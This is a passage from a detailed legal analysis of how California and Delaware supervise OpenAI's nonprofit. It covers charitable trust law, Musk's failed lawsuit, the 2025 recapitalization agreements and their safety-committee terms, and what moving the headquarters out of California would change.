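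An attorney general can try to have the nonprofit dissolved. The consumer group Public Citizen urged Delaware to seek revocation of the OpenAI nonprofit's charter under section 284 and to move OpenAI's assets to a separate charity. In a letter to Bonta, it argued that California could also seek dissolution, under sections 6510 and 6511. The California argument is weaker because the nonprofit is chartered in Delaware, and as a rule only the state that chartered a corporation can dissolve it. Even the chartering state may fail. New York chartered the National Rifle Association, which has its headquarters in Virginia, and New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the group for misuse of funds. The judge ruled out dissolution but let the rest of the case proceed. In 2024 a jury found the group's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable for millions of dollars, and the judge then barred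 him from paid work there for ten years.

### Which state's charity law applies

California's statute clearly reaches OpenAI's nonprofit. It's less clear whether Bonta could judge the board's conduct by California law or would have to apply Delaware's.

The petitioners argued for California law. They accepted that Delaware law covers the nonprofit's bylaws and meetings under the internal affairs doctrine. But they cited *Lidow*, the case about the ousted chief executive, for the principle that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the dispute. OpenAI has always been headquartered in California, and it built up its staff, technology and donations there.

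*Lidow* only partly supports the petitioners, since it concerned retaliation against a whistleblower, not a charity board's decision about its own structure. A Delaware judge would probably consider a board's duty to its charity a clear example of an internal affair. The petitioners' best reply is that a dispute over donated property concerns the public as well as the board, and that California's legislature deliberately included out-of-state charities in its statute.

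Whether California or Delaware law applies could change the outcome. The OpenAI nonprofit's 2015 certificate promised that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but a later amendment removed that promise. Under the California cases that the petitioners cite, money given before the amendment, and perhaps technology built with it, would still be subject to the old purpose. Under Delaware's more corporate approach, the amendment would be more likely to stand. The original promise was loose, though, and the words "when applicable" would give OpenAI's lawyers ample room to argue under either law.

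OpenAI's lawyers answered Bonta on 15 May 2025, in a letter that the newsletter Obsolete obtained and described in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they declined to argue about Bonta's authority, the internal affairs doctrine or the choice between the two states' laws. They said these questions weren't worth addressing while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. This was sensible, because conceding California's authority would have hurt OpenAI if talks broke down, and denying it would have annoyed an official whose approval the company needed.

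They did deny that OpenAI had breached any charitable trust, and their argument depends on what counts as the charity's property. In 2019 the nonprofit moved assets into a new for-profit arm that it controlled. OpenAI says the nonprofit received a stake of equal value in return, based on an independent valuation. It says that stake, which the nonprofit never gave away, has since been its main charitable asset. The petitioners count the staff, the research and the models themselves as charitable assets, and they doubt that the nonprofit got a fair price. Investors could earn up to 100 times their money before the nonprofit received its share, so the petitioners thought that share might be worth little.

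OpenAI has the stronger argument on precedent. As its lawyers pointed out, the petitioners' main cases involved fraudulent telemarketers and charities that handed property to their own members, and the consent rule for hospitals doesn't apply to an AI company. The petitioners had the stronger argument about control, at least against the plan they were attacking. But OpenAI announced on 5 May, ten days before its lawyers wrote their letter, that the nonprofit would stay in charge, so they could call the petition's central complaint out of date.

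The two attorneys general never had to settle which law applied, and the question may matter less than the petitioners thought, because California could enforce duties that arise under Delaware law. *Not for Private Gain* took that view and asked both officials to enforce the duty Delaware law imposes on the nonprofit's directors. On that view, Bonta would need to show only that the California statute covers OpenAI, which is the easier part of his case.

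### Musk's attempt to do it himself

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best test so far of whether a private person can do the attorney general's job. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for their own profit.

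Donors usually can't sue over how a charity spends their gifts, but a state can let others sue. California gives that right to a charity's own officers and directors, to people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and to a *relator*, a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue. Musk asked for relator status, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025 because he had not shown that his suit would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Delaware didn't join him either, and Jennings told the court in December 2024 that she was conducting her own review.

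Without the states' help, Musk had to argue that he had rights of his own. He claimed that his donations, together with promises Altman and Brockman had made to him, had created a specific charitable trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring but thought the case could depend on whether that trust existed. OpenAI (2025) asked her in October to reject the trust claim without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she declined and sent the claim to a jury, although she found the evidence unclear. Musk had originally brought 26 claims, and a filing by OpenAI (2026) shows that four remained for trial against the company and its executives.

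At trial, Musk sought much the same remedies that an attorney general could. He asked that OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, that OpenAI return to nonprofit form, and that Altman and Brockman be removed as officers, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. OpenAI complained that he had switched to new remedies on the eve of the trial. Its lawyers also argued that his gifts came with too few conditions to create a trust, and that any trust had ended when he stopped giving in September 2020. As part of the defense, they told the jury that two attorneys general already oversaw the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

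On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue OpenAI, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

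Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed this in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, though it doesn't follow that Musk would have won. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It's unclear whether he has filed it. Fortune reported that the judge expected him to have a hard time on appeal.

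Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim about OpenAI's 2019 transfer could still be in time until 2029. Any such suit would have to overcome the agreement that Attorney General Rob Bonta made with OpenAI in 2025.

Whether the law should make private suits this hard is debatable. Musk was a competitor with a grudge, and if anyone in his position could sue, rivals could tie up in court any charity they wanted to weaken. But in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let minority trustees sue their own college because an attorney general may not learn of wrongdoing, or may not grasp how much it matters. Musk's case supports that worry to some extent, because it made internal OpenAI documents and sworn testimony public, which a confidential investigation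 would not have done.

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon accused Musk of repeatedly trying to take over the nonprofit for personal gain. The timing, a few weeks before jury selection, suggests that the letter was partly a litigation tactic. Charity law gives the states little power over Musk, who no longer has any position at the nonprofit, so they would probably have to rely on competition law. Still, an attorney general who protects a charity's assets from its directors also has reason to care about outsiders who want those assets.

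Members of the public can write to an attorney general but have almost no way to make one act. In 2026, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit and the company's expected stock-market listing. The coalition later asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which it called evidence of self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders, as Russell reported for The Sacramento Bee.

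### Why the power stops at OpenAI

Charitable trust authority depends on assets that a charity received or earned for its purpose. Anthropic's money came from investors who bought shares and customers who bought services, so an attorney general has no charitable gift to protect. xAI was never a charity either. OpenAI's lawyers described xAI to California Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025 as a public benefit corporation chartered in Nevada. If a company such as Alphabet funds a charity, states gain power over the charity but not over the company's AI models.

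A public purpose in a PBC's charter doesn't change this, because enforcing it is up to shareholders. According to a follow-up letter by Not for Private Gain (2025), no shareholder had done so in any reported case in the decade or so since Delaware created the form. The letter also raises a problem that applies to OpenAI as well, which is that the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, not the PBC's. They can hold the nonprofit's directors to their duty to use whatever control they have, but they can't use charity law to stop the PBC from doing something that the nonprofit has no right to stop. The most important subject of the 2025 negotiations was therefore exactly which rights the nonprofit would keep.

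The limit also affects how founders choose to organize. The petitioners feared that other startups would copy OpenAI by collecting tax-exempt donations first and letting private investors in later. Founders could just as easily decide never to start a charity, since attorneys general can enforce charitable obligations only against developers that have taken them on. A developer that does start as a charity will find those obligations hard to escape. If the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that publishes open models, tried to become a company, Washington's attorney general could demand that the value of its assets remain devoted to charitable purposes.

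## What did California and Delaware obtain from OpenAI in 2025?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to challenge OpenAI's recapitalization, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). In exchange, OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, most of them the same in both states. The nonprofit kept the right to choose the PBC's directors and received written guarantees that it could stop the release of a dangerous model. The recapitalization also removed the caps on investors' profits.

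### A year of negotiation

Public Citizen pressed for action well before either state publicly took any. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* lists four earlier letters to Bonta between January and September 2024 arguing that OpenAI was no longer operating as a nonprofit.

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. Bonta's office sent OpenAI its questions in December, but its investigation had probably begun in the spring of 2024. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half.

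Three weeks after Bonta's office sent its questions, OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan on 5 May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, later acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with both states, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan, and OpenAI had been hearing from civic groups, so the attorneys general can't take all the credit.

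By 15 May, OpenAI had offered much of what the two states announced in October. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. The letter did not mention a safety committee with power over releases, or any rule for cases where safety and profit conflict. Those terms better show what the states gained in the five months after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

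In that period, reports linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide and to a murder-suicide. Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI together on 5 September that "the recent deaths are unacceptable", in a passage Obsolete quotes. They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. The argument was especially useful to Jennings because Delaware's consumer law protects Delaware's residents, but if safety is part of the charity's mission, she could press OpenAI about deaths anywhere.

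On 11 September, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a $100 billion stake in the PBC. Public Citizen wrote to both offices the next day, urging them to reject the plan. OpenAI's value without the profit caps was then about $500 billion. Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the value added by removing the caps, which might well exceed $100 billion. It also wanted any payment to go to new, independent charities because it regarded the nonprofit as a rubber stamp for the business, but neither state required this.

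OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

### The terms the two states share

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by four campaigners who had opposed the first restructuring plan, matches Delaware's paragraphs to California's. Most address the same topics in the same order.

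| Subject | California's memorandum | Delaware's Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PBC directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them | Same |
| Safety and security decisions | PBC directors may consider only the mission | Same |
| Halting a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order it | Same |
| Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | Within a year, one current director besides the committee's chair | Within a year, two, including the chair |
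| Notice of a change of control or mission | 21 days | Same |
| Meetings with the attorney general | Nonprofit directors twice a year, PBC executives quarterly | Same |
| The state's experts | The nonprofit pays reasonable costs | Same |
| Headquarters | Stay in California, subject to directors' duties | No such term |
| Notice of moving the headquarters | 21 days | No such term |
| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | Attorney general may go to court |

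The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds them. Its own board can decide to give them up. The agreements give the nonprofit the sole power to appoint directors, but not the sole power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The group worries that investors could use this against directors they think care too much about the mission. That would be difficult for now because the nonprofit started with 26 percent of the shares. If it voted against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other votes would have to be in favor.

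**Safety decisions.** On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", so their usual duty to balance interests does not apply. This rule is in the PBC's charter, so a director who delayed a model for safety reasons could cite it if an investor complained. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not covering areas like lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might also conflict with its mission.

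The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives what its directors receive. These powers are strong on paper, but the memorandum mostly promises to preserve existing ones. It defines them by reference to "current practice" and a September 2024 board resolution. OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly how far the powers went.

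The attorneys general get 21 days' notice of a transaction, but they cannot veto it. In California, the notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general's office can treat an incomplete notice as never filed. The attorney general can then hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The paragraph on costs mentions "making the determination", but nothing in the memorandum lets the attorney general refuse permission. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore agree to a sale of OpenAI after giving three weeks' notice, and Bonta would have to sue to stop it.

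Some of the other terms go beyond ordinary Delaware law. The PBC must report every year on progress toward its mission, to the public as well as its stockholders. Most of its directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the eight directors in October 2025 as plausibly not independent: Altman, who is an employee, and three others whose businesses were OpenAI customers or stood to gain from its work. OpenAI considered those three independent.

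The memorandum's response to the deaths is much weaker than the September letter's. OpenAI promises only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". A company that already has some safeguards could keep that promise without adding new ones.

### What only California obtained

The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about California's economy that mention thousands of jobs and "over a billion dollars" a year in economic benefit. The first commitment is that the nonprofit will keep its headquarters in California and the PBC will be based there too. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI had reportedly considered leaving California during the negotiations.

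The headquarters commitment is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded in good faith that staying would harm the mission, they could argue that the memorandum allowed OpenAI to leave. Bonta's announcement that OpenAI would "remain right here in California" is firmer than the memorandum's text.

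Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI expressly accepted. A judge there would decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise to stay, but would have to apply Delaware law to determine what its directors owed the company.

California's most useful gain may be an admission that would make it hard for OpenAI to deny that Bonta can supervise its nonprofit. In May, OpenAI's lawyers had declined to argue about the extent of Bonta's authority. By October, OpenAI had signed a document stating that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California", which is one of the facts that bring an out-of-state charity under California's charity statute. The document's opening paragraphs also name the nonprofit as an example of the organizations the statute covers.

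In return, the memorandum describes the directors' duties as arising under Delaware law, although the petitioners had wanted California law. California can enforce these duties as Delaware law defines them.

Delaware's published list has no comparable promise that OpenAI will keep its charter there, but in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), the Delaware Governor's Office welcomes the news that OpenAI "will continue to call Delaware home". Jennings would presumably learn of a plan to reincorporate, because OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant governance changes.

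### How binding are they?

California's memorandum is a contract. A senior assistant attorney general and OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it, it has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Because no judge approved it, California must sue and prove a breach to enforce it. The state can't go straight to asking a judge to hold OpenAI in contempt, as it could if OpenAI broke a court order. The memorandum sets no fines.

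Delaware's document is formally a statement by Attorney General Jennings that she does not object. Its force comes mostly from its conditions and from powers she already had. If OpenAI ignored the conditions, she could argue that she no longer had reason to hold back, and could sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of their duties. After the deal, Jennings suggested she would be willing to sue, saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

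Both offices protected themselves in case OpenAI had misled them. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave him, and it lapses if OpenAI left out material facts. He also reserved all his rights. The campaigners now say that OpenAI did withhold facts. If they proved it, Bonta could object to the deal without showing that OpenAI had broken any of its new promises.

Undoing the recapitalization would still be very hard, because investors have put in money relying on it and a judge would hesitate to take their shares away. An order to comply with a particular term, such as a demand to add an independent director, is much more realistic.

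### What had changed a year later

The two states had given OpenAI a year to appoint a second nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback while working at OpenAI. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

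In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also warned readers not to take his joining as an endorsement, and said outsiders should judge OpenAI by behavior and results they can verify. He is therefore unlikely to approve decisions without scrutiny, but he is one of eleven directors.

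Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two nonprofit-only directors including Kolter. California's condition is less clear, saying that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, someone already on both boards should have left the PBC's. If it means anyone on the board at the end of the year, Christiano counts. The second reading is more natural because the two states were negotiating the same point, and even OpenAI's critics accept that he met the requirement.

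The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in autumn 2026, says OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, since it treats the coalition's May letter to Bonta as its own. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, including two finance executives who joined in July 2026. The PBC's directors therefore mostly oversee themselves, a problem Not For Private Gain had raised a year earlier. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

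The report card also criticizes OpenAI's safety record. Some of this criticism is stronger than the rest:

- It says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and fund the Safety and Security Committee properly. There is no such term. There is a right to free help from the PBC, including staff and access to its models, and if the two boards disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee is short of staff, its directors have a way to get more.
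- It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own details spread the closures over about two years. At least two came before the agreement. The Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face hack, is the most relevant.
- It complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission. The memorandum fixes the mission as the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation stated it at the time, and OpenAI's lawyers were already quoting a version without the word "safe" in May 2025. The requirement to put safety before profit is a separate term.

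The evidence on conflicts of interest is more troubling. According to the report card, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares. It also reports that Altman has more than $2 billion in stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Owning shares in a supplier isn't in itself a breach, and directors can handle a conflict properly by disclosing it and staying out of the decision. But the memorandum requires "robust" conflict policies, and an attorney general could reasonably ask how OpenAI applied them to the Cerebras deal.

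In May 2026, the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's stock-market listing and to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) also cites text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives as grounds for asking whether Microsoft hand-picked the board. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta a year earlier that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and had never controlled the company.

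The request for a valuation is reasonable, though Delaware had already paid Moelis to analyze the deal. Delaware's announcement includes no figures from that analysis, so the public can't check whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The nonprofit's stake did grow during the negotiations. Not For Private Gain estimates that the $30 billion under discussion in January 2025 was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, compared with 26 percent, or $130 billion, in October. The nonprofit also got a warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. But it lost the right to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped.

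By December 2026, the nonprofit was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Taylor had presented this wealth as a main benefit of the deal, a direct path to "major resources before AGI arrives". It also creates a conflict, because halting an important release could cost the nonprofit billions of dollars, and the warrant pays out only if the PBC grows quickly. Not For Private Gain warns that this will bias the Safety and Security Committee toward speed.

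Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether the committee has ever used its power. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his views. The attorneys general have better access because they can raise the subject at their regular meetings with the company. Not For Private Gain had urged them to require that the committee's decisions be recorded in writing when they were made, instead of relying on OpenAI's assurances.

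Bonta promised in October 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Both offices have since investigated the Hugging Face hack, but Bonta's lawsuit over the hack does not seek to enforce the memorandum.

### Did two reviewers get more than one would have?

Together, California and Delaware probably obtained slightly more extensive terms, and considerably more secure ones, than Delaware could have alone. A determined Delaware attorney general acting alone could probably have won the terms on directors, safety decisions and the committee by threatening to sue, since Delaware chartered the nonprofit and Delaware law governs its board.

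California would have had a harder time acting alone. OpenAI could have argued that Bonta had no authority to regulate the board of a Delaware corporation, and a court might have taken a year or more to decide. But that argument would have gained OpenAI little, because Jennings was reviewing the same deal for Delaware and OpenAI would still have had to satisfy her.

Having two reviewers also makes the terms harder to undo. If a future attorney general in one state lost interest or wanted to please the company, OpenAI would still owe the same commitments to the other state, which the first state could not waive.

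The terms that only California obtained mostly protect California's own interests. Keeping the headquarters in San Francisco helps the state's tax revenue and makes the company easier to supervise, but it does little for the nonprofit's beneficiaries elsewhere. A state that wants to keep a major employer also has a reason not to push it too hard. Delaware has a similar reason because it relies on charter fees.

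That may help explain why neither office insisted on the two changes the critics wanted most, a nonprofit board separate from the PBC's and a payment to independent charities. The reason may also be legal. Both offices would have had to persuade a judge that OpenAI's directors had breached their duties, and after May 2025 the directors could answer that they had kept control. Because both offices' cases shared this weakness, having two reviewers added little leverage on those questions.

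## Can a developer escape California by moving its headquarters?

In September 2025, while California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. SFist, relaying the Journal's unnamed sources, described the move as a "last-ditch" option if Attorney General Bonta's investigation went badly. Investors had promised about $19 billion on condition that they get shares in a restructured company, so OpenAI could lose the money if Bonta blocked the plan.

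OpenAI denied the report. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* cites a spokesperson as saying there were no concrete plans to move. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes a statement to the San Francisco Chronicle that the company had "no plans to leave". Both denials are compatible with the Journal's account, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

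Leaving California would have done little to free OpenAI from the state's legal powers. A threat to leave could still have influenced Bonta, because state officials care about jobs and tax revenue as well as their own authority.

### What a move to Texas would change

Suppose OpenAI moved the headquarters of both the Foundation and the PBC to Austin, kept their Delaware charters and went on serving users in California. For the move to count, Altman and his senior colleagues would have to run the company from Austin, though most of the engineers could stay in San Francisco. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its top officers direct its activities, and that an office directors visit only for board meetings doesn't qualify.

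| Power | What California would keep | What it would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity supervision | Authority over the Foundation while it does business or holds charitable property in the state | Much of its argument for applying California law to the board |
| Consumer law | Suits over harm to Californians, and over conduct before the move | Most suits over harm in other states |
| Frontier AI statute | The developer's safety and disclosure duties | Possibly some protection for employees who move |
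| Taxes | Tax on profits from sales in California | Income tax on employees who leave |
| 2025 memorandum | Every term, except perhaps the promise to stay | The headquarters itself |
| Power of its courts | Cases connected with California | Cases with no connection to California |

California's charity statute would still cover the Foundation if it kept an office or property in the state for its charitable work. Even if it moved everything to Texas, California's attorney general could argue that the assets the nonprofit had built up in San Francisco were still subject to its old obligations. But the petitioners who wanted California law to govern the board relied on OpenAI always having been headquartered there, and that argument would weaken each year after a move. Delaware's power would not change, and Texas would gain some, because Chapter 123 of the Texas Property Code lets that state's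 attorney general intervene in court cases involving charities. OpenAI might therefore end up with three states overseeing it instead of two.

Bonta could still bring consumer cases on behalf of ChatGPT's users in California. OpenAI's *Unlocking Economic Opportunity in the Golden State* (2025) puts their number at more than nine million a week, the most of any state.

A move would make it harder for California to act on harm in other states. In *Norwest Mortgage v. Superior Court* (1999), a California appeals court refused to let people in other states use the Unfair Competition Law against a lender for acts outside California. The lender was chartered in California but had its headquarters in Iowa. The law may cover a decision OpenAI makes in San Francisco that harms someone in Ohio, but it probably wouldn't cover the same decision made in Austin. By OpenAI's figures, Californians send about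 60 million of the more than 330 million ChatGPT messages that Americans send each day, so a case limited to Californians would leave out more than four-fifths of American use.

Moving now would not affect the suit Bonta filed in November 2026, because OpenAI ran the tests at issue while headquartered in San Francisco. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged practices. In a later case about conduct in Texas, California could probably count fewer violations.

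California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, defines developers by their computing power and revenue, regardless of location. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Austin, it would owe the same safety disclosures, though it would have a slightly better constitutional argument that California was regulating another state's company. The statute's protection for employees who report dangers might not cover those working in Texas.

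California taxes a company's profits based on how much it sells to customers in the state, so moving the headquarters would barely change OpenAI's corporate tax. OpenAI probably has little profit to tax, since Obsolete cites a projection that it will burn $115 billion in cash through 2029.

The state has much more at stake in personal income tax, which has a top rate of 13.3 percent. An engineer who moves to Texas, which has no income tax, stops owing California tax on her future salary. California can still tax part of a stock award that she earned while working there, but generally not the gain on shares she already owns and sells after moving. Those gains could be very large at a company that is about to go public. But any employee can move to Texas before selling, even if the company stays in California.

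After moving, OpenAI would still be bound by the governance commitments in the California Department of Justice's memorandum. It would also have to give 21 days' notice and justify breaking its promise to stay by citing its directors' duties. A wish to avoid state oversight would be a poor justification, since that oversight exists to protect the charity's mission. A judge would be unlikely to order a company to move back, but the attorney general could argue that the move released him from his promise not to object to the recapitalization. That promise depends on there being no material change to OpenAI's business or operations that would make its information out of date. OpenAI would answer that the condition covered only the period before the deal closed, which is the more natural reading.

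California's courts would lose the most authority. Anyone can now sue OpenAI there over almost anything it has done, wherever it happened. Several plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits lived in other states, including Texas and Georgia. After a move, plaintiffs like them would have to sue in Texas, in Delaware, or in their own states if the company's ties there were strong enough. Texas caps punitive damages and California generally doesn't, so OpenAI would gain a real advantage over private plaintiffs, but much less of one against Bonta.

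### Why threatening to leave can work

The prospect of OpenAI leaving worried politicians who had no part in the legal review. SFist pointed out that a departure would embarrass Governor Gavin Newsom, who was positioning himself for a presidential bid and did not want California to look hostile to business. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Bonta, who is also an elected official, in the weeks before the deal about OpenAI staying in the city, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report.

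Even a small chance that a developer will leave can affect an official's decision. The memorandum estimates OpenAI's benefit to California at over a billion dollars a year. An official who believed that figure and saw a 5 percent chance of losing all of it would expect to lose over $50 million a year on average, and might accept slightly weaker terms to keep the company in the state. The true loss would be smaller, because many of the staff would find other work in California.

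OpenAI has pointed to the AI industry's economic importance to California without making a threat. Its August 2025 report on the state's economy noted that California had 33 of the 50 leading private AI companies. That month its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom that the AI sector was adding "billions of dollars of revenue to the budget". The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state to treat compliance with federal and international safety frameworks as compliance with its own law. Asianet Newsable calls OpenAI's months of talk about its economic importance a "subtle hint" that jobs and capital could leave.

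Bonta had good reasons to doubt that OpenAI would leave. The company had nearly 800,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco's Mission Bay district, according to Hoodline. Egan (2026), the city's chief economist, calculates in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* that companies in the city received 60 percent of US venture capital for AI between 2023 and 2025. Researchers who refused to move could join Anthropic or a startup without leaving town. Timing was an even bigger problem, because the $19 billion depended on restructuring soon and OpenAI could not have moved fast enough to stop Bonta from suing. Delaware would have continued its own review in any case.

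A threat to expand elsewhere would have been more credible than a threat to move the headquarters. Fox Business' *OpenAI says this state will play central role in artificial intelligence development* reports that OpenAI's New York office was already its largest after San Francisco, with room to triple in size. Egan's figures show that San Francisco's older tech companies have kept a shrinking share of their payroll in the city. OpenAI could do the same without telling the state, because the memorandum's promise covers only the headquarters.

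Egan's figures also weaken the argument about jobs. San Francisco lost 17,900 tech jobs between 2023 and 2025, even though Bay Area companies raised $405.5 billion in venture capital. Older companies were cutting staff, and AI companies employ fewer people relative to the money they raise. If OpenAI had left, the city would have lost fewer jobs than one might expect from the company's valuation.

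By October, Altman had dropped any threat to leave California. About two weeks before the deal, he told Bonta that OpenAI would not leave or sue if the state blocked its plan, according to Asianet Newsable. On the day of the announcement, he posted that OpenAI was not going to "threaten to leave if sued". Obsolete points out that this contradicts what executives had been telling the Journal. OpenAI may have changed its approach, since Bonta was ready to sue and pressure might have made a settlement harder.

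### Did California approve the deal to keep jobs?

The memorandum gives critics grounds for suspicion. Its introductory clauses say that OpenAI will hire more people in California, expand its offices and generate "material local and state tax revenue". The first numbered term directly links this growth to Bonta's decision not to object, saying that OpenAI is "now able to expand its footprint in California" as a result of the agreement. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reports that the decision followed "a heavy lobbying campaign". In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Orson Aguilar of the nonprofit LatinoProsperity says the deal shows the tremendous influence a corporation can have.

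The objection also has a legal basis, because more jobs in San Francisco do not help most of the charity's beneficiaries. Pennsylvania's attorney general faced the same criticism when he fought the Hershey sale.

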